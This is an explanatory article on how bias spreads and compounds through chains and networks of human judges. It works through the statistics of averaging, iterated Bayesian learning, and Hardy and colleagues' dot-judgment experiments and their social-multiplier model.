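# How social networks pass on and amplify individual bias, and whether resampling past judgments can correct it

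## Bias, noise and judgments that depend on one another

Bias amplification in a social network occurs when people who see others' judgments make biased judgments more often than people who judge alone. It can occur wherever people judge in sequence and each group learns something about the previous group's decisions, as when a website tells readers how many others endorsed a claim. Psychologists, economists and statisticians have studied how biases spread through such sequences and whether changing which earlier judgments people see can reduce the effect.

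Suppose eight people each look for one second at a picture of 100 dots, 49 green and 51 blue, and guess which color is more common. Each earns a little money for every green dot, whatever they answer, which makes them somewhat more likely to see green. Six of the eight say green. Eight new people, paid the same way, are told that six of eight chose green before they see the picture and guess. Their guesses depend on the dots, their own wish to see green, and the count, which the first group's wishes have already influenced. Hardy, Thompson and colleagues (2023), in *Resampling reduces bias amplification in experimental social networks*, used this setup in their experiments and tested a correction called resampling, which adjusts the count before the next group sees it.

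A *judgment* is a person's answer to a question, either a choice between two options or a number. *Social information* is what a person sees of other people's judgments before making their own; here it is the count. A *generation*, or wave, is a group of people who judge at the same stage and whose judgments the next group sees. A *collective estimate* is a single answer computed from many people's judgments, such as an average or a majority vote. *Bias* is a systematic lean toward one answer regardless of the evidence. *Noise* is error that varies unpredictably between judgments and cancels out when many judgments are averaged.

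The psychologist Daniel Kahneman distinguished two common uses of the word "bias" in an interview with Nesterak, *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*. It can mean an average error, or a psychological mechanism that inclines a person toward one mistake rather than another. Hardy and colleagues use the word in a sense closer to the mechanism. For them, a biased person tends to choose the color that pays, whether or not it is the right answer, so the definition also works for questions that have no right answer. When there is a right answer, bias can also be measured by the average error. Kahneman pointed out that noise can be seen only in the spread of many judgments.

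### What averaging removes

Suppose that people guess the number of green dots in a picture that has 50. Their wish for green pushes the average guess up to 55, a bias of 5. Individual guesses scatter around 55 with a standard deviation of 20, which is a variance of 400. If *n* people guess independently, the expected squared error of their average is

squared error of the mean = bias² + variance / *n*

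| People averaged | Bias² | Variance / *n* | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 400 | 425 |
| 4 | 25 | 100 | 125 |
| 16 | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| 100 | 25 | 4 | 29 |
| 10,000 | 25 | 0.04 | 25.04 |

Guesses above and below 55 offset each other, so averaging more of them brings the result closer to 55, not to 50. The top row gives the mean squared error of single judgments as bias squared plus noise squared, an equation Kahneman called trivial and extremely important.

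The average of a very large crowd can therefore have little random error and still be far from the truth. In *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments* (2018), van Dolder and van den Assem analyzed three competitions in which visitors to Dutch casinos guessed how many objects a large container held. Because a few guesses were enormous, they preferred the geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the guesses and converts the result back. In 2015 the container held 22,186 objects, and the geometric mean of 407,622 guesses was 41,278. This was 86 percent too high and closer than only about half of the individual guesses. With that many guesses the variance term is negligible, so nearly all of the remaining error was shared by the players. They were free to talk to one another, so some of it may have spread by conversation. In the two earlier years the geometric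 mean was 19 and 32 percent too low. The direction of a shared bias can evidently change between two versions of nearly the same task, and adjusting for the 2014 error would not have corrected the 2015 figure.

Van Dolder and van den Assem also split individual error more finely, into a bias shared by the whole population, a personal bias that stays the same across a player's guesses, and noise that varies from guess to guess. Averaging one player's repeated guesses removes only the noise. Averaging across players also removes the personal biases, since some people lean high and others low. The variance of personal bias was about twice that of noise, so averaging an unlimited number of guesses from one player would be about as accurate as averaging single guesses from one and a half players.

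Whether a bias is personal or shared depends on the group. In a crowd where half the people want green and half want blue, the two biases cancel out in the average, as noise does. If everyone who wants green is in one group, its members share that bias, and averaging their judgments does not remove it.

When the judgments are choices, a larger crowd can be more likely to get the answer wrong. If bias raises each person's chance of saying green to 55 percent on a picture where blue is more common, the majority of 101 independent people is wrong about 84 percent of the time, and the majority of 1,001 is wrong more than 99 percent of the time. This is the reverse of Condorcet's jury theorem, a classical result showing that the majority of a group of independent people becomes more reliable as the group grows, provided each person is right more often than not.

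### When one error reaches many people

The table assumes that judgments are independent, but social information makes them depend on one another. In the dot case, six of the first eight people might have said green partly by luck. Once the next eight see the count, that luck pushes all of them in the same direction, so it no longer averages out across their generation. Arbuzov (2026) makes the general point in *Decision System Engineering* that noise shared by judges acts exactly like a shared bias.

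The size of the loss depends on the correlation between errors, ρ, which is 0 when they are independent and 1 when they are identical. For judges whose errors all have the same variance and the same correlation with one another,

variance of the mean = variance × [ρ + (1 − ρ) / *n*]

The bracket cannot fall below ρ, however large *n* becomes. In the earlier example, a modest correlation of 0.25 raises the expected squared error of a 100-person average from 29 to 128, slightly more than the error of an average of four independent people. Arbuzov expresses this as an effective number of judges, *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]. Twelve evaluators whose personal biases correlate at 0.9, perhaps because they trained together, remove bias about as well as 1.1 independent ones. Averaging still reduces their noise, so the panel's scores are steadier than one member's but almost as biased.

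Even when a crowd's judgments are biased and correlated, their average is no less accurate than its typical member's judgment. Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2014), in *When Is a Crowd Wise?*, call a crowd wise if a weighted average of its judgments has an expected squared error no larger than that of a member picked at random. Crowds tend to remain wise by this standard because averaging reduces variance even when it doesn't reduce bias. They reanalyzed an experiment on sports betting in which the information given to participants increased their individual biases. The crowd's predictions were not especially accurate, but they were still more accurate than those of individuals in every condition. In their analysis, the best crowd is one whose members' errors are negatively correlated, so that one person tends to err high where another errs low. Independent errors fall between this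 case and copying, which makes errors positively correlated.

### Log-odds, the logistic function and Markov chains

The models in this field need a rule for how one person combines a lean with evidence, and a way to follow the result across generations. Bayes' rule, the standard account of how beliefs should change with evidence, supplies the combination. With two rival hypotheses, a person starts from prior odds and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio: the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the other is. Logarithms turn the multiplication into a sum:

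log-odds after the evidence = log likelihood ratio + log prior odds

Griffiths and Yuille (2006), in *A Primer on Probabilistic Inference*, use the example of a box with two coins, one fair and one that lands heads 90 percent of the time. Someone picks a coin at random, flips it ten times and gets ten heads. The odds are now about 357 to 1 that it is the heads-prone coin. The natural logarithm of those odds is 5.88, and each head contributed 0.588. A person who started with odds of 10 to 1 in favor of the fair coin would subtract 2.30 and get 3.58, or odds of about 36 to 1 in favor of the heads-prone coin.

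The prior, the probability a person gives a hypothesis before seeing the evidence, thus adds the same amount to the sum however the coin lands. It can therefore represent a bias, a tendency to favor one answer regardless of the evidence. Hardy and colleagues treat a count of other people's guesses as one more term in the sum.

The logistic function converts log-odds *L* back into a probability:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*L*))

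Log-odds of 0 give a probability of 50 percent, 1 gives 73 percent and 3 gives 95 percent. A change in log-odds shifts the probability most near 50 percent, so a lean matters most when the evidence is weak. An extra 0.5 takes an undecided person from 50 to 62 percent, but takes someone already at 95 percent only to 97. Hardy and colleagues let *p* be the probability that a person answers green, so their simulated people sometimes pick the less likely option, and two with the same lean and the same evidence may answer differently.

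A Markov chain is a sequence of random states in which the next state depends only on the present one. The number of people who say green in each generation forms such a chain if every generation sees only the count from the one before. In a simpler example, each generation is one person, who says green with probability 0.8 if the previous person said green and 0.4 if the previous person said blue. If the first person says green, the chance of green in the following generations is 80 percent, then 72, then 69. If the first person says blue, it is 40 percent, then 56, then 62. Both sequences approach two thirds. The chain's stationary distribution, meaning the long-run frequencies of its states, is therefore two thirds green and one third blue, whatever the first person said. The effect of a chance result in the first generation fades, but a bias shared by every new person persists because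 each generation adds it again.

### Three questions about a biased network

A claim that a network amplifies bias may be about individual people, an estimate computed from their judgments, or accuracy. One of these can improve while another gets worse.

For individuals, the test is whether people who see social information choose the favored option more often than people who judge alone. A higher rate does not by itself show that their own lean has grown, because they may be following the count of other people's choices. Hardy and colleagues fitted a model that accounts for this count and estimated the average lean toward the rewarded color at 0.268 in log-odds for people judging alone and 0.371 for people in networks, with uncertainty intervals that just overlap. Given a perfectly ambiguous picture and no count, people with those leans would choose the rewarded color about 57 and 59 percent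 of the time.

A crowd's average estimate can stay the same while individual estimates change a great deal. If four people guess 10 too high, four guess 10 too low, and social contact within each camp doubles those errors, every person is twice as biased but the average of the eight is still exactly right. *How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within, are affected* similarly compares two crowds of three, one with errors of 12, −14 and 3 and the other with errors of 0, −2 and 1. Both averages are a third of a unit from the truth, but the mean squared error of the individuals is 116.33 in the first crowd and 1.67 in the second. The average can also change when no individual estimate does. If six people guess 10 too high and two guess 10 too low, the average is 5 too high. Without the two low guesses, it is 10 too high.

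Accuracy depends on both bias and noise, so it can improve while bias gets worse. The guesses in the earlier example had a bias of 5 and a variance of 400. If social information raises the bias to 8 and halves the variance, the expected squared error of one person's guess falls from 425 to 264. But the expected squared error of the average of 100 guesses rises from 29 to 66, even on the generous assumption that people's errors remain independent.

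Bias and accuracy also rose together in the first dot experiment of Hardy and colleagues. Participants who earned money for one color chose it on 56.2 percent of judgments when alone and 61.8 percent in networks, while their share of correct answers rose from 60.8 to 64.6 percent. The rewarded color was the right answer on exactly half of the pictures, so these figures imply that correct answers rose from 67.0 to 76.4 percent on pictures where that color was more common and fell from 54.6 to 52.8 percent on the others.

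## Bias passed along a single line of learners

The simplest network in which bias can travel is a line of people who each learn from what the previous person produced, a process called *iterated learning*. Languages pass from one generation to the next this way, and language evolution researchers built the first models of it. A learner receives some data, such as a few sentences, forms a hypothesis about the language they came from, and then produces new sentences, which become the next learner's data. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, worked out what happens in the long run if every learner follows Bayes' rule.

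In their model, the learner's bias is the prior, which they interpret as how much evidence a learner needs before adopting a hypothesis, whether because of earlier experience, limited memory or something innate. The long-run result depends on how learners use the probabilities from Bayes' rule to choose a single hypothesis.

### Learners who sample

Suppose a language can put adjectives before nouns (A) or after them (B). Every learner starts with a prior of 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B, and hears one phrase from the previous learner, who uses the wrong order 10 percent of the time. Bayes' rule then gives

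P(A, after an A phrase) = (0.7 × 0.9) / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1) = 0.955

P(A, after a B phrase) = (0.7 × 0.1) / (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9) = 0.206

These are posterior probabilities, the probabilities after the evidence. A learner who *samples* adopts each hypothesis with its posterior probability, so the learner still adopts A about one time in five after hearing a B phrase. Psychologists call this probability matching, and Griffiths and Kalish cite reviews that found it common in human learning.

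The chance that the next learner adopts A depends on which phrase the previous learner is likely to produce:

if the previous learner has A: 0.9 × 0.955 + 0.1 × 0.206 = 0.880

if the previous learner has B: 0.1 × 0.955 + 0.9 × 0.206 = 0.281

The chain settles when as many learners switch from A to B as from B to A. The chance of leaving A is 0.120 and the chance of leaving B is 0.281, so the long-run share of A is 0.281 / (0.281 + 0.120), or 70 percent, which equals the prior. If the first learner has A, the chance of A in the next three generations is 88, 81 and 76 percent. If the first learner has B, it is 28, 45 and 55 percent. After ten steps, the chance of A is within half a percentage point of 70 percent in both cases.

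The match holds for any set of hypotheses. Write P(*h*) for the prior, P(*d* | *h*) for the chance that someone with hypothesis *h* produces data *d*, and P(*d*) for the average of that chance over the prior. Assume that at some generation the learner holds each hypothesis with its prior probability. The next learner then receives data *d* with probability P(*d*), and adopts *h* with probability P(*h* | *d*) = P(*d* | *h*) P(*h*) / P(*d*). Adding up over all possible data,

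Σ P(*h* | *d*) P(*d*) = Σ P(*d* | *h*) P(*h*) = P(*h*) Σ P(*d* | *h*) = P(*h*)

P(*d*) cancels in the first step, and the last sum is 1 because it covers all the data a person with hypothesis *h* could produce. The next learner therefore also holds each hypothesis with its prior probability, so the prior is a stationary distribution of the chain.

The rest of the proof follows from a standard theorem about Markov chains. A chain with finitely many states approaches a single stationary distribution from any starting point if it can eventually get from every state to every other and does not cycle with a fixed period. In the example, the first of these conditions would fail if speakers never made mistakes and every phrase contained an adjective, because every later learner would then keep the first learner's language.

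Griffiths and Kalish also showed that the process is the same as Gibbs sampling, an algorithm statisticians use to explore complicated probability distributions by redrawing one variable at a time. In the chain, the two variables are the hypothesis and the data.

When each generation learns from more data, a line of learners takes longer to converge to the prior but still does so. Griffiths and Kalish simulated learners choosing among 260 small languages. The long-run frequencies of the languages matched the prior whether each learner heard one utterance or ten. With ten, a language typically lasted several generations before another replaced it.

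A chain of samplers therefore does not amplify bias. Learners far down the line choose A 70 percent of the time, just as a learner with no data would. But the chain does lose information. Even if the first learner had excellent evidence for B, learners ten generations later would choose A almost as often as they would have without that evidence.

The proof assumes that all learners have the same prior and sample from the posterior. It also assumes that each learns from one person, receives no other evidence, and knows how likely that person is to produce each piece of data under each hypothesis.

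### Learners who pick the most probable hypothesis

A *maximizer* always adopts the hypothesis with the highest posterior probability. In the example, the posterior probability of A is 95.5 percent after an A phrase and 20.6 percent after a B phrase, so a maximizer adopts the order of the phrase it hears, and the prior never changes its decision. Since mistakes are equally common in both directions, each language ends up with half of the learners and the bias disappears.

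If speakers use the wrong order 40 percent of the time, a B phrase is such weak evidence for B that A is still 61 percent probable after a learner hears one. Maximizers then adopt A whatever they hear, and B never returns. This happens whenever the error rate exceeds 30 percent, the prior probability of B.

| How learners choose | Error rate | Chance of A after A | Chance of A after B | Long-run share of A |
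|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 0.1 | 0.880 | 0.281 | 0.70 |
| Sampling | 0.4 | 0.710 | 0.676 | 0.70 |
| Maximizing | 0.1 | 0.900 | 0.100 | 0.50 |
| Maximizing | 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

The even split at an error rate of 0.1 requires every phrase to be informative. A phrase without an adjective fits both languages equally well, so a maximizer who hears one adopts A, which the prior favors. If half of all phrases lack an adjective, an A speaker is followed by a B speaker only after putting an adjective in the wrong place, which happens 5 percent of the time. A B speaker is followed by an A speaker after the same mistake or after any phrase without an adjective, which together happen 55 percent of the time. The long-run share of A is then 0.55 / (0.55 + 0.05), or about 92 percent.

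Maximizers reach the same result with any prior for A between 50 and 90 percent, not just 70 percent. With a prior of 51 percent, maximizers end up choosing A 92 percent of the time, while samplers stay at 51 percent. For maximizers, which hypothesis the prior favors can matter a great deal even when the strength of the preference hardly matters.

*Innateness and culture in the evolution of language* (Kirby, Dowman and Griffiths, 2007) uses maximizers to explain how a weak bias can produce strong regularities in language. Its learners slightly favor languages that treat all words alike, for example by forming the past tense of every verb in the same way. An earlier conference paper with the same title (Dowman, Kirby and Griffiths) gives figures for languages with four meanings and four ways to express each. Four verbs that can each take any of four past-tense endings would be an example.

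Under one weak prior, a fully regular language is only 1.7 times as probable as a language with four different endings. The four fully regular languages, out of 256 possible, together have 2.3 percent of the prior, and a chain of samplers would keep them at that share in the long run. In a chain of maximizers, their long-run share is 58 percent when each learner hears ten examples from the previous speaker, and 84 percent when each hears three. Three examples cannot cover four verbs, so the learner must guess at least one ending, and a maximizer always guesses in the direction of the bias.

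Kirby, Dowman and Griffiths inferred that if a weak bias can have much the same effect as a strong one, natural selection has little effect on the bias's strength, and the genes behind it can drift. Smith, Perfors and colleagues (2017), in *Language learning, language use and the evolution of linguistic variation*, also concluded that weak biases can have strong effects as they accumulate over repeated transmission, but added that the opposite can also happen. The case in which a prior of 0.7 left no trace is an example.

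### A chain of human learners

An experiment published in 2007 tested whether chains of people move toward their biases. The participants were 288 psychology students at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette. On each trial, a student saw a horizontal bar and used a slider to set the height of a vertical bar, trying to learn how height depended on length. During 50 training trials, another bar then showed the correct height. The student then completed 50 test trials without corrections, half of them with new horizontal bars. The heights one student chose in the test became the correct heights in the next student's training. The students did not know that others would learn from their answers.

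The experimenters ran 32 lines of nine students. The first student in each line learned one of four relationships: height rose linearly with length, fell linearly with length, followed a U-shaped curve, or had no relation to length. Earlier research had found that people expect rising linear relationships and learn them fastest.

In 28 of the 32 lines, the students' answers converged on a rising linear relationship, usually within a few generations. Three lines settled on a falling linear relationship, and one did not settle. All eight lines that began with the falling relationship passed it on for at least one generation, and most later abandoned it. What the first student learned therefore affected the early generations, as the theory predicts, but usually not the last.

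The result supports the prediction that transmission reveals the learners' bias, but it is weaker evidence about whether the chain reproduces that bias or exaggerates it. If people give most of their prior probability to rising lines, samplers would produce rising lines most of the time, and maximizers might produce them even more often. Distinguishing samplers from maximizers would require an independent measure of the prior and longer chains, since nine generations are too few to establish long-run frequencies.

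### Several predecessors, and evidence from outside

Most people learn from more than one person. In *Iterated learning in populations of Bayesian agents*, Smith (2009) simulated an unlimited population in which each learner hears a few utterances and then samples one of two languages. If all of a learner's utterances come from one randomly chosen member of the previous generation, the share of the population using each language converges to that language's prior probability, as in a single line of learners. If each utterance can come from a different person, the shares usually do not converge to the prior.

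In one case, the languages started with equal shares, the error rate was 5 percent and one language had a prior of 0.51. That language ended up with 55 percent of the population when learners heard two utterances, 98 percent when they heard three and more than 99 percent when they heard five. Smith's learners therefore exaggerated the bias more when they had more data, which is the opposite of what maximizers do.

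The learners in this model assume that everything they hear comes from one language. Someone who hears two utterances from language A and one from language B concludes that one of the three was a mistake. At a 5 percent error rate, the evidence favors A by 19 to 1, although the speakers may have been split 2 to 1. Learners therefore adopt the majority language more often than its share of the utterances justifies, and its lead grows with each generation. Smith notes that convergence to the prior might return if learners allowed for several speakers with different languages.

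A language can become the majority even if learners are biased against it. With a prior of 0.6 for A and three utterances per learner, A took over if its initial share was above about 45 percent. Below that, B took over, although every learner leaned toward A. The outcome depended on A's initial share, and the bias only shifted the threshold.

Learners can make a similar mistake with a single predecessor. In *When extremists win*, Navarro, Perfors and colleagues (2018) imagined twelve jurors who pass around a notepad to cast preliminary votes, and each can read the imprint of the previous vote. All of them have watched the same trial and believe with probability 0.6 that the plaintiff has the stronger case. Yet each juror treats the previous vote as new evidence that is right 90 percent of the time, then votes by sampling from the updated belief. A juror who reads a vote for the defendant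 votes for the plaintiff with probability 0.143, and one who reads a vote for the plaintiff votes for the defendant with probability 0.069. The long-run share of votes for the plaintiff is 0.143 / (0.143 + 0.069), or 67 percent.

The chain exaggerates the jurors' bias even though they all share one prior and all sample. The previous juror's vote reflects trial evidence that the next juror has already considered, so the jurors count the same evidence twice. They give too little weight to their own view and too much to their neighbor's, which makes them overconfident as a group. The most common outcome in the simulations was a unanimous vote for the plaintiff, and the second most common was a unanimous vote for the defendant.

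When every learner also sees evidence from outside the chain, the facts no longer fade from it, though bias still affects the result. Suppose A and B are rival answers to a factual question, with the same priors of 0.7 and 0.3, and every learner sees evidence that is seven times as probable if B is true as if A is. Before listening to anyone, each learner has odds of 0.7 to 2.1, or 1 to 3, in favor of B. The proof for samplers still holds with these odds in place of the prior, so the chain settles at 25 percent for A. Learners with no initial lean would settle at 12.5 percent. Navarro and colleagues report that earlier work by Perfors and Navarro reached a similar conclusion for languages that people use to talk about the world around them, where the chain ends up close to what learners would believe given that world. The dot task of Hardy and colleagues also supplies outside evidence at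 every step, because every participant looks at the picture.

### Learners with different priors

Navarro and colleagues ran four sets of simulations to test whether a chain of people with different priors settles at the average of those priors. They found that the people who hold their views most firmly have disproportionate influence.

In the first set, each learner hears ten sentences, some of which follow a grammatical rule, and then produces ten for the next learner. Half of the learners have a weak bias toward the rule. They behave as if they had already heard three sentences, two of which followed it, so they expect it 67 percent of the time. The other half have a strong bias against the rule and behave as if they had already heard eleven sentences, one of which followed it, so they expect it 9 percent of the time. The two groups' expectations average 38 percent, but the share of sentences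 that follow the rule falls to 27 percent in the mixed chain.

The weight that each learner gives to their own prior accounts for the difference. After ten sentences, a weakly biased learner's prior makes up 3 of 13 real and imagined sentences, a weight of 0.231. A strongly biased learner's prior makes up 11 of 21, a weight of 0.524. The long-run average is the average of the two expectations with these weights:

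(0.231 × 0.667 + 0.524 × 0.091) / (0.231 + 0.524) = 0.267

Weakly biased learners in the mixed chain followed the rule 36 percent of the time, instead of the 67 percent they would have reached among themselves. Strongly biased learners moved less, from 9 percent among themselves to 17.5 percent in the mixed chain. Longer messages increase this imbalance. If learners passed on a single sentence, the strongly biased would have about 1.2 times as much influence as the weakly biased. With ten sentences they have 2.3 times as much, because the weakly biased adjust more readily to what they hear.

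A small minority of strongly biased learners can influence how the whole chain behaves. In another simulation, 5 percent of learners were almost certain that the rule held, and the other 95 percent had no bias either way. The average expectation that the rule held was about 52 percent, yet learners followed it almost 80 percent of the time. When Navarro and colleagues replaced the samplers with maximizers, nearly everyone followed the rule by the hundredth generation.

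In *When extremists win*, Navarro and colleagues also simulated numerical judgments by learners whose biases varied continuously, combining two distributions of biases with three patterns of confidence. Mixing the learners always made their beliefs more alike, but it shifted the average belief in only one of the six combinations. In that combination, the learners with the most extreme views were also the most confident, and most of the extreme views lay on one side. When confident learners were balanced on opposite sides, their effects on the average canceled out.

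Mixing different types of learner can also affect two biases in the same task differently. Navarro and colleagues simulated learners who sorted eight items, arranged along a line, into two categories. The learners followed a standard psychological model of similarity instead of Bayes' rule. Mixing them hardly changed the average tendency to group neighboring items together, but almost erased the differences in how evenly they divided the items. This happened because learners with a strong tendency toward uneven groups produced them, and the other learners preserved the groupings they received.

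Navarro and colleagues then used people's answers to build chains of Americans and Australians. Before the 2016 Australian election, they asked who would be prime minister after it. The options were Malcolm Turnbull and Bill Shorten, who led the two main parties, and two retired leaders, John Howard of Australia and Gordon Brown of Britain. Eighty people gave a probability for each. The Australians gave Turnbull 47 percent and Shorten 35, while the Americans spread their probabilities almost evenly. Another 320 people, 196 of them recruited as Americans, answered after imagining that a friend had recommended one of the four options, chosen at random. The imagined friend followed Australian politics closely but had been drinking. The Americans took the advice 60 percent of the time. The Australians mostly ignored it and chose Turnbull 58 percent of the time.

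Navarro and colleagues simulated a chain of learners by drawing one participant's answer, then drawing someone who had received that answer as advice, and so on. This is a fair substitute for a real chain because each person's answer depended only on the advice they saw. In a chain of Americans alone, Brown was the most common answer at 42 percent, followed by Turnbull at 30 percent. Once Australians made up 10 to 20 percent of the chain, Turnbull became the most common answer. When Australians made up 90 percent, the Americans chose Turnbull 47 percent of the time and Brown 24 percent. The Australians' own answers changed much less as the mixture changed.

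The chain of Americans alone did not reproduce their prior either, since the Americans who gave probabilities directly had assigned Brown only 23 percent. The Americans in the chain may have differed among themselves, or used the advice in a way the model does not describe. Chance could also have contributed, as only about 50 Americans saw each piece of advice. The unequal influence of the two groups is easier to explain, because the Americans followed the advice and the Australians did not. The Australians also knew more about the question, so in this case their influence made the Americans' answers more sensible. In the simulations, a confident minority has the same influence whether or not it is right.

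## Bias that compounds when each generation sees a count of earlier judgments

The jurors who read the imprint of one earlier vote ended up exaggerating a bias they all shared. The same can happen when people see how many members of a whole group chose each answer. Hardy and colleagues modeled this case for the dot task. In their model,

log-odds of saying green = α(*k* − *n*/2) + γ + β

Here *k* is the number of people in the previous generation who said green, out of *n*. The weight α measures how strongly a person responds to that count, γ is the evidence in the picture, and β is the person's own bias toward green. When *n* is 1, the model is the same as the chain of jurors.

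### From a count to a probability

The formula is Bayes' rule in log-odds form, with the count as a second piece of evidence:

log-odds that green is more common = log likelihood ratio of the count + log likelihood ratio of the picture + log prior odds

The last two terms are γ and β. Adding the two likelihood ratios this way assumes that the count and the picture are independent given the true answer.

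The first term requires an assumption about how other people's judgments come about. Hardy and colleagues assume that a person treats each predecessor as independently right with probability 1 − ε. If green really is more common, the *k* people who said green were right and the other *n* − *k* were wrong, which has probability (1 − ε)^*k* × ε^(*n* − *k*). If blue is more common, the roles are reversed, and the probability is ε^*k* × (1 − ε)^(*n* − *k*). Dividing the first by the second gives

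likelihood ratio of the count = [(1 − ε)/ε]^(2*k* − *n*)

and taking the logarithm gives

log likelihood ratio of the count = 2 log[(1 − ε)/ε] × (*k* − *n*/2)

so α = 2 log[(1 − ε)/ε]. Every green judgment adds log[(1 − ε)/ε] and every blue judgment subtracts the same amount, so an even split adds nothing. Changing one predecessor's answer from blue to green raises the sum by α, because it removes a judgment for blue and adds one for green.

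Hardy and colleagues estimated α at 0.232 and the average β toward the rewarded color at 0.371 from the judgments in their first experiment. Solving for ε shows that this α corresponds to a belief that each predecessor is right 52.9 percent of the time. On a perfectly ambiguous picture, where γ is 0, a person who is paid for green and sees no earlier judgments says green 59 percent of the time. If six of eight predecessors said green, two more than half, the count adds 0.232 × 2 = 0.464 to β, which brings the total to 0.835 and the probability to 70 percent.

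The last step, from log-odds to a choice, assumes probability matching. Pérez-Escudero and de Polavieja (2011), in *Collective Animal Behavior from Bayesian Estimation and Probability Matching*, had derived the same rule from the same two assumptions to explain how animals follow one another. They applied it to three sets of experiments in which three-spined sticklebacks, a shoaling fish, chose between two refuges after seeing where other fish or replicas went. One value fitted all three sets well, with the fish behaving as if others were right 2.5 times as often as wrong. That corresponds to an α of 1.83, about eight times the estimate for people in the dot task.

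### From one generation to the next

If all *n* people in a generation see the same count and have the same bias, each says green with the same probability *p*. The number who say green follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in *n* tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability *p*. That number becomes the next generation's count, so the counts form a Markov chain.

Replacing each count with its expected value, *np*, approximates the average behavior of this chain. Hardy and colleagues do not report the following figures, which are calculated from the model using the fitted values α = 0.232 and β = 0.371, with groups of eight and γ = 0.

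The first generation judges alone and says green 59.2 percent of the time, which gives an average count of 4.73 out of 8. The 0.73 above an even split adds 0.232 × 0.73 = 0.17 to the second generation's log-odds, for a total of 0.54. The second generation therefore says green 63.2 percent of the time. Its average count is 5.06, which adds 0.245 to the third generation's log-odds, and so on.

| Generation | Says green, using average counts | Says green, exact chain |
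|---|---|---|
| 1 (alone) | 59.2% | 59.2% |
| 2 | 63.2% | 62.9% |
| 3 | 64.9% | 64.4% |
| 4 | 65.7% | 65.1% |
| 5 | 66.0% | 65.3% |
| Long run | 66.2% | 65.5% |

The exact figures are slightly lower because real counts vary around their average and the logistic curve flattens as it rises. A count above the average therefore raises the probability by less than a count equally far below the average reduces it. Most of the increase comes in the second and third generations.

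The whole distribution of counts shifts as well. About 30 percent of groups of eight people judging alone would have six or more members who say green, compared with about 45 percent in the chain's stationary distribution. The chain recovers quickly from an unusual start. If nobody in the first generation says green, people in the next three generations say it 36, 53 and 60 percent of the time.

A chain of learners who sample settles at the prior, but this chain goes past the prior because people misjudge how their predecessors reached their answers. They treat each answer as evidence of the true color, although it also reflects the predecessor's wish for green. Each generation therefore adds its own bias to a count that already contains the same bias.

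### The multiplier

A short formula gives the approximate size of the effect. Write *L* for the log-odds of saying green once the chain has settled. With average counts,

*L* = α*n*(*p* − 1/2) + γ + β

Near 50 percent, a small change in log-odds changes the probability by a quarter as much, so *p* − 1/2 is about *L*/4. Substituting this and solving for *L* gives

*L* ≈ (γ + β) / (1 − α*n*/4)

The multiplier is therefore 1 / (1 − α*n*/4). With the fitted α and groups of eight, α*n*/4 is 0.464 and the multiplier is about 1.9. It also equals the sum 1 + 0.464 + 0.464² + …. The first term is a person's own bias, the second is the previous generation's bias as it reaches them through the count, and the third is the bias of the generation before that. Without the approximation near 50 percent, the log-odds rise from 0.371 to 0.671, a factor of 1.8.

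Economists call a ratio like this a social multiplier. In *The Social Multiplier*, Glaeser, Sacerdote and Scheinkman (2002) found significant multipliers for the effect of education on wages, the effect of demographics on crime, and group membership among Dartmouth College roommates.

Since β does not appear in the multiplier, a weak bias grows by the same factor as a moderate one. A person who says green 51 percent of the time when judging alone would say it about 52 percent of the time in the network. An early abstract, *Population-level amplification of perceptual bias* (Hardy, Thompson and colleagues, 2020), predicted that social interaction can amplify even weak biases.

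The multiplier depends on how many people the count covers. If it covered 16 people instead of eight, and each judgment still carried the same weight, the chain would settle at about 83 percent green instead of 66. With 16 people, the short formula is no longer reliable. It gives a multiplier of 14, but the log-odds rise only by a factor of 4.3, because the logistic curve flattens well before the bias can grow that much.

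### When a group can lock into either answer

The formula divides by zero at α*n*/4 = 1, and the chain behaves differently above that value. If a group has no bias, the picture is ambiguous, and 51 percent of one generation happens to say green, the next generation's log-odds of saying green are α*n* × 0.01. When α*n* is 4, the log-odds are 0.04, which corresponds to 51 percent again, so the lead persists. When α*n* is larger, the lead grows until the flattening of the curve stops it. A lead for blue grows in the same way, so the group can settle on either color, depending on which one gets ahead early.

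Brock and Durlauf (2001), in *Discrete Choice with Social Interactions I*, found the same kind of threshold in a logistic model of social influence. Above a certain strength of influence, more than one average choice is self-consistent, meaning that people who respond to that average reproduce it. The mathematics is closely related to that of Hardy and colleagues' model, although people in Brock and Durlauf's model follow others because they want to conform, while those in Hardy and colleagues' model treat others' judgments as evidence.

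With the fitted α, a group without bias reaches the threshold when the count covers 18 people. A shared bias makes it harder for a group to lock into the opposite answer. For people with a β of 0.371 and an ambiguous picture, a stable majority for blue becomes possible only when α*n*/4 exceeds about 1.46, which takes a count of 26 people. With a count of 30, the chain can stay near 98 percent green or near 7 percent green, and the dividing line is at about 37 percent. These calculations assume that every additional judgment counts as much as the ones before. If people respond to the percentage who said green instead of the number, a larger group would be no closer to the threshold than a small one.

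The groups of eight in the experiment were well below the threshold for lock-in because their members gave the count so little weight. People who judged alone were right 60.8 percent of the time. If participants had assumed each predecessor was that accurate, α would have been 0.88 and α*n*/4 would have been 1.76, enough for a group to lock into either color on an ambiguous picture. That assumption would be fair for independent judgments, but the judgments in the count are not independent after the first generation.

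In a finite group, lock-in does not last forever. The logistic function never reaches 0 or 1, so any count can follow any other, and the chain has a single stationary distribution. Above the threshold, this distribution can have two peaks, and its average may be a state the group is rarely in. Holehouse and Pollitt (2022), in *Non-equilibrium time-dependent solution to discrete choice with social interactions*, solved for how Brock and Durlauf's model changes over time in a finite group. They found long-lasting but temporary states, and noted that many social and economic systems reach equilibrium too slowly for it to matter in practice. In the example with 30 people, a group at 7 percent green would cross the dividing line in one generation only if at least 12 members said green by chance, which has a probability of less than one in a million.

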